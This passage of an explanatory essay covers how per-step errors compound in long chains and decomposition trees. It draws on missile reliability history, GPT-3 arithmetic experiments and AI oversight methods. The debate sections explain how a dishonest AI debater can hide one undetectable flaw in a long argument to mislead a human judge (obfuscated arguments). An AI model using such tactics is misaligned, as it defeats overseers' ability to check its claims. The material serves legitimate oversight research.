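# How per-step errors multiply in long chains and deep task decompositions

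## The formula, the reliability it demands and the assumptions behind it

A long calculation or a rocket with thousands of parts can go wrong at many points. Suppose that a result depends on n steps, that each step is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the result. The result is then right with probability p to the power n. Under this multiplication model of error, steps that seem very reliable individually can make up a process that almost never works. At 99% per step, a run of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, a run of a hundred succeeds 37% of the time, and a run of a thousand succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

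Missile engineers ran into this in the 1940s. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts and had attended closely to detail. Robert Lusser then derived the product law for series systems: if a system works only when all of its components work, its reliability is the product of theirs. (Høyland and Rausand describe Lusser as a mathematician and outside consultant. He was an aircraft designer who had helped to develop the V-1 himself, and he worked out his theory of reliability more fully in the United States in the 1950s.)

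The product law replaced some worse rules. According to a textbook passage on the website Technocrazed, the engineers first assumed that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. When that proved too optimistic, they tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which did even worse, and they reached the product only with the help of the mathematician Erich Pieruschka. The story may be too neat, but the arithmetic is easy to check. For two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, the weakest-link rule gives 0.80, the average gives 0.875, and the product gives 0.76, which is lower than either part alone. The gap widens quickly with more parts. Carhart (1952) calculated in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a RAND Corporation paper, that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components would work 5% of the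 time.

### Decomposition trees and the supervision of AI

The same arithmetic matters to people who hope to supervise AI systems by splitting work into pieces. They start with a question too hard to answer directly, split it into subquestions, split those again, and combine the answers upward. This produces a decomposition tree, in which each subquestion with its answer is a node, the original question is the root, and the nodes without subquestions are the leaves. In such a tree, a step is the work done at one node.

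Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project on using machine learning for deliberation, motivates such trees with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is too little for most questions about an unfamiliar field of physics. The person could clearly do a lot more if they could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each with the same abilities and the same 15 minutes, but so fast that their answers arrive immediately. The experiment then gives every copy 100 copies of its own, and so on. Factored cognition refers to arrangements like this, in which workers who do not see the whole problem do many small, mostly independent tasks that add up to a long piece of thinking.

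Decomposition matters to AI safety because it may help people train models on tasks too complicated for them to evaluate, where they can't teach a model by demonstrating the task or judging its attempts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for the harder problem, trains a model on that signal, and repeats the process. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists other oversight methods that rely on decomposition, such as recursive summarisation, and warns that subtasks can lose context or lack a clear specification.

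If the answer at the root of the tree is used to train the next model, that model can learn an error made at a node. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a model that behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time. In a very small tree that combines ten of the model's decisions, where any one failure spoils the result, the failure rate is 9.6%.

### The formula and its inverse

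If steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is the product of their separate probabilities. A chain of n steps, each right with probability p, is therefore entirely right with probability p^n. If ε is the per-step error rate, meaning the probability that a step goes wrong when its inputs are right, then p = 1 − ε and the formula becomes (1 − ε)^n. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very nearly −ε, so the formula is close to exp(−εn). This approximation is slightly too high. For a hundred steps at 99%, it gives 36.8%, while the exact value is 36.6%.

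The exponential form is easier to think with because εn is the expected number of errors in a run. One expected error leaves a 37% chance of an error-free run, whether the run has a hundred steps that each fail 1% of the time or a million steps that each fail once in a million. Raising that chance to 90% requires reducing the expected number of errors to about 0.1.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 364 steps | 1,000 steps |
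|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 2.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 90.5% |

A designer usually knows the number of steps n and the target accuracy r for the result, and needs to find the largest per-step error rate ε that meets the target. Solving p^n = r gives ε = 1 − r^(1/n), which is about −ln(r)/n. This comes to about 0.105/n for a 90% target and 0.01/n for a 99% target, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the permissible error rate.

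Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive the same expression from a different starting point. They consider a language model that works through N steps, checks each intermediate result, and retries the step if the check rejects it. Some wrong results will pass the check. To guarantee that the whole chain fails with probability at most δ, even in the worst case their assumptions allow, the share of wrong results among the accepted ones must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). More retries do not loosen this requirement, because they only make the model less likely to run out of attempts.

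If every question in a tree splits into three subquestions and the splitting goes five levels deep, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes. (A tree with branching b and depth d has (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) nodes.) The root is right only if all 364 nodes are right, so if each node is right 99% of the time, the root is right 2.6% of the time.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical report on building reliable problem-solving out of unreliable parts, models the reliability of a task tree as a recurrence. A node's answer is right if the node combines its inputs correctly and all of its children's answers are right. If every node does its own step correctly 99% of the time, a leaf is right 99% of the time. A node one level up also depends on three leaves, so its answer is right 96.1% of the time. Accuracy then falls to 87.8%, 66.9% and 29.6% at the next three levels, and to 2.6% at the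 root. Most of the drop comes in the last two levels, so a small pilot with a shallow tree would look fine.

For the root of this tree to be right 90% of the time, ε has to be about 0.00029, or one error in roughly 3,450 nodes. One more level would roughly triple the number of nodes and cut the allowed error rate to about a third. Ought's thought experiment requires far greater reliability, because each person has 100 assistants. Two rounds of delegation, with every assistant in use, make a tree of 10,101 nodes. For its root to be right 90% of the time, the error rate can be at most about one in 96,000 nodes.

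Aksu works through a tree with branching 3 and depth 4, which has 121 nodes, and a weak solver that gets only 55% of the leaves right. If nodes combine their inputs correctly 90% of the time and nobody checks the results, accuracy falls to 15% after one level and 0.3% after two. Reducing the error rate at each node to 1% divided by 121, or about 0.008%, is enough to hold the whole tree's failure rate to 1%. Aksu calculates that seven checks per node would achieve this if each check is four times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. But this assumes that the checks err independently, and checks by copies of the same model may well not.

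A third way to use the formula is to find how many steps a process can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level, s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this number, the horizon length, as ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, the horizon is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999.

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this, though people usually read p^n as bad news about long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on any test of single steps, but it multiplies the horizon by ten. Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate, so steady exponential progress on long tasks would look like dwindling progress on short ones. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration. It rests on assumptions similar to those in Yann LeCun's argument that text generation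 must go astray, and those assumptions do not hold in their own experiments.

### Four assumptions

p^n is correct only if four assumptions hold: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, any error makes the whole chain fail, and the number of steps the result needs is known. A real process can violate any one of these without violating the others, and some violations make p^n too high while others make it too low.

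The assumption of a constant error rate is the least troublesome of the four, as long as the rates differ only from step to step. The product of the separate accuracies then replaces p^n, and when the error rates are small, the result depends mainly on their sum. With an expected 0.364 errors spread evenly over the 364 nodes of the tree above, the root is right 69.5% of the time. Even the extreme case of concentrating all the expected error in one node lowers that only to 63.6%. A rate that climbs during a run is a more serious problem, because tests on short runs then underestimate the sum.

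The assumption that every error is fatal is often false. A fatal error leaves the root wrong whatever the later steps do. A recoverable error makes the root wrong unless a later step corrects it. An inconsequential error leaves the root right even if no step corrects it. For example, if the root question is whether 347 + 512 is more than 500, a slip in the last digit of the sum doesn't change the answer. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a language-model system that splits problems recursively. On a task of joining letters from a list, errors in subproblems often carried over into the parent's answer when the system merged the parts, and could then reach the root. But the system could also recover from errors at individual steps.

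p^n is the probability that every step is right. If a run without errors always gives the right answer, the root is right with probability at least p^n. The probability can be higher because a run may recover from some errors, and others may not affect the answer. How much higher depends on the process, and work on arithmetic in transformers has produced a formula that includes a rate of recovery.

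The number of necessary steps looks like the most innocent quantity in the formula, but somebody has to decide what counts as a step. Carhart's missile shows why this matters. He took 5% as a tolerable rate of failure and asked how good the components would have to be. If the missile consists of five components, such as the motor and the warhead, each may fail 1% of the time. If it consists of 50 smaller ones, each may fail only 0.1% of the time. It is the same missile with the same reliability in both cases, so neither p nor n means anything without the other. The same goes for a language model, where a step might be a word, a line of working or a whole subquestion. Someone who measures accuracy per subquestion and then counts words will get a very gloomy answer, and a wrong one. (With a million-move puzzle, the choice of step size turned out to be part of the solution.)

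The n in p^n also counts only necessary steps. Carhart noted that most missile components were in series, so that any one failure brought the missile down, whereas a piloted aircraft had standby components and a copilot. He calculated that a guidance system with a reliability of 75% would reach 94% if the missile carried two of them and either could do the job. Adding the second system raises reliability, whereas p^n falls as n grows. A decomposition tree can have the same redundancy if several branches supply separate evidence for one conclusion and the conclusion would survive the loss of a branch. The total number of nodes then overstates n.

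### What survives without independence

People most often attack the assumption that steps are independent, but the formula p^n can hold without it. If the steps are ordered so that every node comes after its children, the chain rule of probability says that the chance that all steps are right equals the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, times the chance that step 3 is right given that both were, and so on. This holds for any process. If each of those conditional chances equals p, the product is p^n, even if the errors are otherwise dependent. Liu and colleagues prove their bound this way and note that it does not require independence between steps.

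Subtracting each of those conditional chances from one gives the hazard, the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far. So the formula requires a constant hazard. If the steps are also independent, a researcher can test each one on its own, without running the earlier ones, and multiply the scores.

Aksu gives two standard bounds on the probability that all n steps are right when we know only each step's error rate ε across all runs, not how the errors depend on each other. The chance that at least one step errs is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of error, so the chance that all are right is at least 1 − nε. All the steps cannot be right more often than any single step is, so the chance that all are right is at most 1 − ε. For the tree with 364 nodes and ε = 0.001, the probability that all nodes are right is between 63.6% and 99.9%, compared with 69.5%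 if errors are independent.

Reliability reaches the upper bound when all the errors fall in the same runs, so that one run in a thousand goes wrong at every node and the other 999 are perfect. It falls to the lower bound when no two errors share a run, so that the errors spoil as many runs as possible. The upper bound matches the old saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which Carhart repeats in the same paper as his product figures. The saying is correct as an upper bound, but the early missile engineers mistakenly treated it as an estimate.

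With ε = 0.001, the probability calculated under independence is close to the lower bound, so dependence between errors could raise it much more than lower it. When errors are more common, the bounds barely constrain the probability. At ε = 0.01, the expected number of errors per run of the tree is 3.64, the lower bound drops to zero, and the probability that all nodes are right could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. The formula's 2.6% therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

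Errors with a common cause tend to cluster in the same runs, so we should expect more clean runs than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its questions and errs on 2% of steps on the other half. A test across all questions would show an error rate of 1% per step, from which the formula predicts that 36.6% of 100-step runs will be clean. The true figure is 56.6%, because every run on the easy half is clean and so are 13.3% of runs on the hard half.

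Bunched errors are less helpful when the nodes are supposed to check one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that current oversight protocols assume a person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly, but that experts will still disagree about some subtasks of hard research questions. The uncertainty in those judgements is correlated, which makes them hard to combine into an overall safety assessment. According to Aksu, if voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the vote of a thousand is no more sharply concentrated than the vote of about ten independent voters. So although correlation produces more flawless runs, it also makes agreement between nodes weaker evidence that a run was flawless.

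Few measurements compare the product of per-step accuracies with the accuracy of the whole workflow. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) reports one such comparison, from a small pilot that it describes as preliminary and confounded. In the workflows it tested, a router assigned each subtask to a cheaper or a more expensive language model. For one router, multiplying the accuracies that models had achieved on subtasks in isolation gave 43.1%, while the measured accuracy of the whole workflow was 27.8%. For another, the product was 77.5% and the measured accuracy was 25.0%.

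The paper interprets a shortfall of this kind as a sign that failures correlate along the chain, but correlation cannot fully explain the second router's 25.0%. If the node accuracies multiply to 77.5%, the error rates add up to at most 0.255, so even the worst pattern of dependence would leave at least 74.5% of runs free of errors. Either the models did worse inside the workflow than they did alone, the plan that divided up the work was faulty, or the pilot's figures are unreliable. The first router's 27.8% is within the range that dependence alone could produce, so it could reflect either dependent errors or scores in isolation that were too high.

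## Arithmetic trees worked by GPT-3, and which errors reach the root

The research collective EleutherAI ran an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. EleutherAI chose arithmetic because a program can generate and mark the problems, and because GPT-3 could barely do it unaided. The results are out of date as a measure of what language models can do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that models now score highly on many multi-step benchmarks, although a small change in how a problem is presented can still cause errors. But EleutherAI set its problems at three depths, so we can still use its results to check whether accuracy falls with depth as p^n predicts.

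In the simpler task, GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, working from the inside out. The operations alternate between multiplication and addition or subtraction. GPT-3 saw ten solved examples before each new problem. In the step-by-step setting, the examples rewrote the whole expression after each operation: (2 + 4 × 8) × 9, then (2 + 32) × 9, then 34 × 9, then 306. GPT-3 could write any number of lines up to a total of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and EleutherAI took the value after the last equals sign as the answer. In the direct setting, the examples gave only problems and solutions.

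A model that writes more also does more computation, which could explain an advantage for the step-by-step setting. To test this, EleutherAI reran the direct setting with blank spaces before the answer, making the text as long as a worked solution. The padding made GPT-3 slightly worse.

| Depth | Step by step | Predicted from depth 1 | Direct | Direct with padding | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
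| 1 | 66.35% | | 15.40% | 13.90% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 44.0% | 4.40% | 2.75% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 29.2% | 1.60% | 1.45% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and nearly eleven times as accurate at depth 3, but accuracy still fell faster with depth than the multiplication model predicts. The predictions in the table assume that every level adds the same amount of work, so accuracy at depth 2 should be the square of accuracy at depth 1, and accuracy at depth 3 should be the cube. This assumption seems about right, since depth 1 resembles a task with two operations and the examples that EleutherAI prints have four. A constant hazard would have multiplied accuracy by 0.66 at each added level, but the second level multiplied it by 0.59 and the third by 0.44.

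Much of the shortfall may come from formatting. EleutherAI called a response malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or if any line was not a valid expression, usually because the brackets did not balance. The share of malformed responses rose with depth from 4.5% to 46.25%. If none of these responses reached the right answer, GPT-3 was right in 69.5%, 53.1% and 32.0% of the well-formed ones. Squaring and cubing 69.5% gives 48.3% and 33.5%, fairly close to the second and third figures. On this reading, the accuracy of the arithmetic followed the formula, while GPT-3 got worse at balancing brackets as depth increased. EleutherAI suggests that the extra nesting was too much for the model, or that the examples did not specify the task well enough.

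A step at depth 3 also took more work than a step at depth 1, because GPT-3 had to copy a longer expression with each operation and repeated multiplication made the numbers larger. EleutherAI reports that mistakes rose from 33.78% at depth 1 to 59.28% at depth 2 and 79.61% at depth 3, and takes this as a sign that individual steps had become too hard. It defines the figure as the share of wrong steps in well-formed responses, but the numbers don't fit that definition. If 32.0% of the well-formed responses at depth 3 were right throughout, at most 68.0% of their steps could have been wrong. The reported figures are close to the share of wrong final answers (33.65%, 60.55% and 82.80%), which would rise with depth even if steps stayed equally hard. The definition could still be correct if many malformed responses were right, but then the match in the previous paragraph was luck and the well-formed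 responses also fell short of the formula.

### The branched task

EleutherAI's other arithmetic task had a true tree structure. Each problem defined three functions, such as f(x) = 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2), g(x) = 5f(x + 2) + 2f(x − 1), and an h that called g twice in the same way. In a decomposition step, GPT-3 received a call such as g(3) and listed the calls that had to be evaluated first, here f(5) and f(2). In a recombination step, it received the values of those calls and computed g(3) from them.

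Testing the formula requires the number of function calls at each depth, which EleutherAI does not state. The natural reading is that depth 1 asks for f, depth 2 for g and depth 3 for h, which makes 1, 3 and 7 calls. GPT-3's direct accuracies support this reading. A call to f takes five operations, and GPT-3's direct accuracy at depth 1 was 2.8%, between its direct scores on nested expressions with four operations and with six (if each level adds two). If depth 1 asks for g instead, there would be 3, 7 and 15 calls.

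| Depth | Factored | Direct | Predicted by level | Predicted by node (1, 3, 7 calls) | Predicted by node (3, 7, 15 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% | | | |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0025% | 0.05% |

Predicting accuracy from the number of levels works well, but predicting it from the number of nodes fails badly, which is odd because the root depends on every node. EleutherAI observes that accuracy decays far faster here than on nested expressions, and it contrasts the exponential growth of this task with the linear growth of the other. But accuracy that starts at 22% will drop faster than accuracy that starts at 66%, even if both tasks have a single step per level. GPT-3 did much better than the number of nodes would suggest, and that is harder to explain than the fast decay.

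Shared causes are one possible explanation. All the calls to f in a problem use the same coefficients, so if the coefficients are easy, GPT-3 will tend to get all of those calls right together. If the calls at each level always succeeded or failed together, there would be only one chance to fail per level, and the prediction by level would be exact. Some calls are also duplicates. For example, one printed problem defines h(x) as 5g(x + 2) + 2g(x + 2), which needs only one value of g.

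The examples that EleutherAI prints from its prompts also contain errors. One correctly reduces f(9) to 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 and gives the right answer, 76, but writes the middle line as 35 + 38 instead of 32 + 44. (The program that wrote the examples seems to have dropped the brackets and worked out 4 × 9 − 1 and 4 × 9 + 2.) Another example is given f(5) = 5 but then uses the true value, 44. If GPT-3 saw the prompts as printed, it was learning from worked solutions in which parent nodes don't use their children's values. The 22% at depth 1 may therefore be partly due to faulty examples, and the task is weak evidence either for or against the formula.

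EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on word problems from MathQA, a dataset where each question has five answer options and guessing scores 20%. GPT-3 scored between 20.77% and 22.48%, with or without worked examples. The steps in these problems often require knowing a relation, such as distance equals speed times time, that the written solutions leave implicit, and splitting a task into steps helps only when the model can do those steps.

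### What the parent does with a wrong answer

EleutherAI noticed that GPT-3 often made a single mistake and carried it to the final answer. On nested expressions, GPT-3 could in principle have recovered, because the original problem was still available to it. In the branched task, a recombination step received only the function definitions and the children's values. A parent can recover by recalculating a child's value from the definitions, but this repeats the child's work. If the parent could not do this, it would have no way to correct a wrong value, and the error would carry through to the final answer.

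A parent is more likely to catch an error when the error is large and the parent can roughly estimate the answer independently. If it requests the population of a town and receives four billion, it can repeat the request, but it will probably accept 40,000 when the true figure is 30,000.

Whether an error matters depends on what the parent node does with the answer. Exact arithmetic is close to the worst case, because nearly any error in a number changes the sum or product. Other operations discard information, which can remove the error too.

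| The parent's operation | When a child's error changes the result | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum or product | Almost always | Another error cancels it, or the parent multiplies it by zero |
| AND (true if all children are true) | All the other children are true | Some other child is false |
| OR (true if any child is true) | All the other children are false | Some other child is true |
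| Maximum | It alters the largest value, or lifts another value above it | A smaller value stays below the largest |
| Rounding | It crosses a rounding boundary | It stays on the same side |
| The parent never uses the answer | Never | Always |

An airline clears a plane for take-off only if it passes every check, which is an AND. Once the plane has truly failed one check, a mistake on another makes no difference to the clearance (though it may matter to the mechanic). If every check should have passed, any one mistake grounds the plane. The same mistake by the same inspector is inconsequential in one case and decisive in the other, so a list of error rates by node cannot tell us how often the root is wrong. (Researchers who study transformers' arithmetic as a graph also separate kinds of node error, and mathematicians distinguish repairable gaps in a proof from fatal ones.)

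### Node influence

The influence of a node is the chance that changing its answer would change the answer at the root. We can find it by changing the node's answer, redoing everything above it, and averaging over the questions that the tree has to handle. When errors are rare, strike without regard to the true answers, and go uncorrected, the chance that the root is wrong is roughly the sum, over all nodes, of each node's error rate multiplied by its influence:

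P(root wrong) ≈ I₁ε₁ + I₂ε₂ + … + Iₙεₙ

If every influence is 1, this is the familiar nε, the expected number of errors. Otherwise the total influence takes the place of n.

Suppose a traveller can get to a meeting by train if it is running and has a seat, or by car if it starts and the road is open. The tree for deciding whether she can get there has seven nodes, with the four conditions as leaves, an AND for each means of transport, and an OR at the root. Suppose also that each leaf is true half the time, independently of the others.

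- The root has influence 1.
- The answer about the train matters only if the car is unavailable, which is so three-quarters of the time. Its influence is 0.75, and the same goes for the answer about the car.
- The question whether the train is running matters only if there is a seat (a chance of 0.5) and the car is unavailable (0.75). Its influence is 0.375, as is that of each other leaf.

The total influence is 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.375 = 4. If each node gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, the root should be wrong about 4% of the time, and an exact calculation gives 3.9%. The multiplication model, which counts all seven nodes, gives 6.8%.

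These influences are averages over different days. On a day when the train and the car are both available, no single error below the root can make her answer wrong, and the root is wrong only 1.1% of the time. Most of that comes from the root's own 1% error rate, and the rest comes from runs in which both branches go wrong at once. Influence measures the effect of one change at a time, so it leaves out such combinations, and the sum is therefore accurate only when error rates are small.

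Low influence can make a large tree much more reliable. Suppose that each parent in the previous section's tree of 364 nodes, which has three children per parent and five levels of splitting, ends up using only one of its three subanswers. Only six nodes then matter to the root for any question, one at each level from root to leaf. At 99% accuracy per node, the root is right 94.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% if it needs all 364. The example is generous, because anyone who knew in advance which subanswer they needed would request only that one, but people exploring a question often don't know.

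### One flaw that nobody can find

Someone who wants the root to be wrong can place errors where they are more likely to reach it than random errors would be. This matters for debate, a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. The hope was that nobody would have to check the whole tree. In a tree of 364 nodes, a leaf is five choices from the root, so a debater who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge straight to it.

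In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a difficulty with this hope. They had tested debate with people as debaters and judge, mostly on physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which is also true of many good arguments. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

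Factoring gives a simple example. A quick test proves that RSA-2048, a very large number, is composite, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how the dishonest debater can continue by splitting each range into smaller ones. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw because the number is composite, but neither can find it.

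Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge might notice that this kind of argument is suspicious. They also gave a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and asserts both A and "A implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false. The debater defends each in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false, then eight, and so on.

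After ten rounds, an argument has 1,024 claims, and the dishonest debater always makes exactly one of them false. A claim picked at random is therefore true 99.9% of the time, but the conclusion is always false. This is the worst case allowed by the bound 1 − nε. If false claims occurred independently at the same rate, 37% of such arguments would contain none. A judge who wants a 90% chance of finding the false claim has to check 922 of the 1,024.

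The problem is hard because the honest argument looks so similar to the dishonest one. In the physics debates, honest trees were also long and conjunctive, so an error at any one of many nodes could undermine them. Two that Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than halfway already had about 30 nodes each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the leaves, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who checks steps at random will always pass the honest argument, but will almost always pass the dishonest one too.

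Some readers of the post suggested letting the honest debater object to the whole argument as suspicious. Barnes and Christiano's side answered that an expert's reasons are often hard to defend in a debate. A physicist may feel, after solving many problems, that a certain approach will make things messy, but the judge has no way to check that feeling. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. This works only when the arguments are short enough to write out, and debate was meant to handle longer ones. The problem also affects iterated amplification. If a decomposition includes questions that the model cannot answer, the tree may give a wrong answer at the root, and we can't always distinguish it from a good tree without unpacking all of it.

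Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. Each node in a robust argument has little influence.

### Probabilities instead of a search for the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets the direction right. Bob's estimate for a claim is compared with what his estimates for its subclaims imply, except in the last round, when it is compared with human judgement.

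Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities can also reflect that exactly one is false, because he conditions each on the answers to the earlier subclaims. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1 and her reward is small. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can avoid losing to a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so each split must have few subclaims.

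But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can again report that each is 90% likely and that exactly one is false, which implies the conclusion is certainly false. Each of his ten estimates is only slightly wrong, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them, and the protocol fails to reward her correct argument.

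Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. In the version used in this part of their proof, a decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaim estimates produce an error of at most ρε in the parent, however the errors are arranged. They show that the smallest such ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of true-or-false functions. It measures the worst effect that many small, coordinated errors can have, whereas influence measures the average effect of changing one answer.

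For an AND of nine true claims, ρ is 9, because Bob can ensure that no two claims are ever false together. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the nine, at least five must fail at once for the conclusion to be false, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. For an OR, all nine must fail together, so ρ is 1. With a 1% error in each claim, the conclusion can be off by 9% for the AND, 1.8% for the majority and 1% for the OR.

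These factors multiply from level to level. With three subclaims per split and five levels, an AND tree of true claims can magnify a small error at the leaves by 3⁵, or 243. If each parent needs only two of its three children, and all of them are true, the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The same factors affect how many debates training requires. In ordinary recursive debate with q subclaims and d levels, an opponent who picks subclaims at random needs about q^d debates to catch a single hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where ρ is the factor per level. This is far fewer than q^d for stable arguments, but no fewer for an AND of true claims.

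The protocol may fail to reward an honest argument that is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest one. The stability requirement therefore limits what debate can be used for but doesn't make it less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on each step to be stable, while conclusions from noisy experiments may be stable enough. One could then require proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate for fuzzier claims.

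They can also make an unstable argument stable by gathering many pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. This again assumes that the pieces of evidence err independently, since otherwise the vote doesn't help. The protocol has no way to check that assumption, and anyone who relies on voting also depends on it for safety.

The theorem also requires the honest prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim in the argument. It doesn't help an expert who recognises the right answer from experience but can't break that recognition down into claims she can answer. There is little data on how often real arguments meet these conditions. According to Irving, follow-up experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments, so a debate experiment that finds no obfuscation is weak evidence that there was none.

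## Arithmetic in transformers and a formula that allows recovery

EleutherAI saw GPT-3 carry single mistakes through to its final answers. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that models also often reached right answers through wrong working. They gave language models three kinds of problem: multiplying numbers with up to five digits; solving logic grid puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet; and choosing the numbers in a list that give the largest sum when no two can be adjacent. Dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems and reuses them, solves the third quickly.

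Dziri and colleagues drew a computation graph for each kind of problem, based on a standard algorithm. Each node is a value, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. In long multiplication, the graph starts with the digits of the two numbers, continues through one-digit multiplications, sums and carries, and ends at the product. It resembles a decomposition tree, except that several later nodes can use the same value.

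The accuracy figures are now out of date. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right without worked examples, and its accuracy fell to near zero on the largest problems. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Neither training it to write out every step nor a much longer training run that cost $50,000 fixed this. When a model got a new problem right, its training data were more likely to contain the pieces of computation the problem needed. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, mostly match patterns from training and don't learn the algorithm.

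### Right answers from wrong working

Dziri and colleagues sorted the nodes into four classes to see where the models went wrong. To multiply 7 × 49, we compute 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then compute 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Value and computation are right, here and at every earlier node | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the computation is wrong | 28 + 6 = 35 |
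| Propagation error | The computation is right but an input is wrong | 28 + 5 = 33 |
| Restoration error | The value is right although the computation is wrong | 28 + 5 = 34 |

(Fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors differ in what becomes of them, whereas these classes depend on where a value came from. The definitions also leave a gap, because a correct computation from a restored value fits none of the four.)

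Nearly all nodes in the first layers of the graphs were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models could do single steps but could not plan and combine them. The larger number of propagation errors is weak evidence for this, since any process that errs rarely and never recovers will show the same pattern. For example, if a 20-step chain goes wrong at step 5 and never recovers, it has one local error and 15 propagation errors.

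A result on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size the paper describes as unseen in training, is harder to reconcile with the multiplication model. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% had at least one error in the graph. The other 17.7% came from flawless working, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of flawless working would have predicted less than a fifth of the true accuracy.

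Dziri and colleagues read this as memorisation. They suggest that training data contains many pairs of factors with their product, but seldom the working in between. That may be part of the explanation, but there are 810,000 products of this size, and it seems unlikely that most of them appear in any model's training data. The model may also have computed the answer in a way that its written steps don't show. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any reasoning. Some of the values counted as errors may have been correct, because Dziri and colleagues marked a value wrong if it did not appear in the standard algorithm's graph.

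### The recursion

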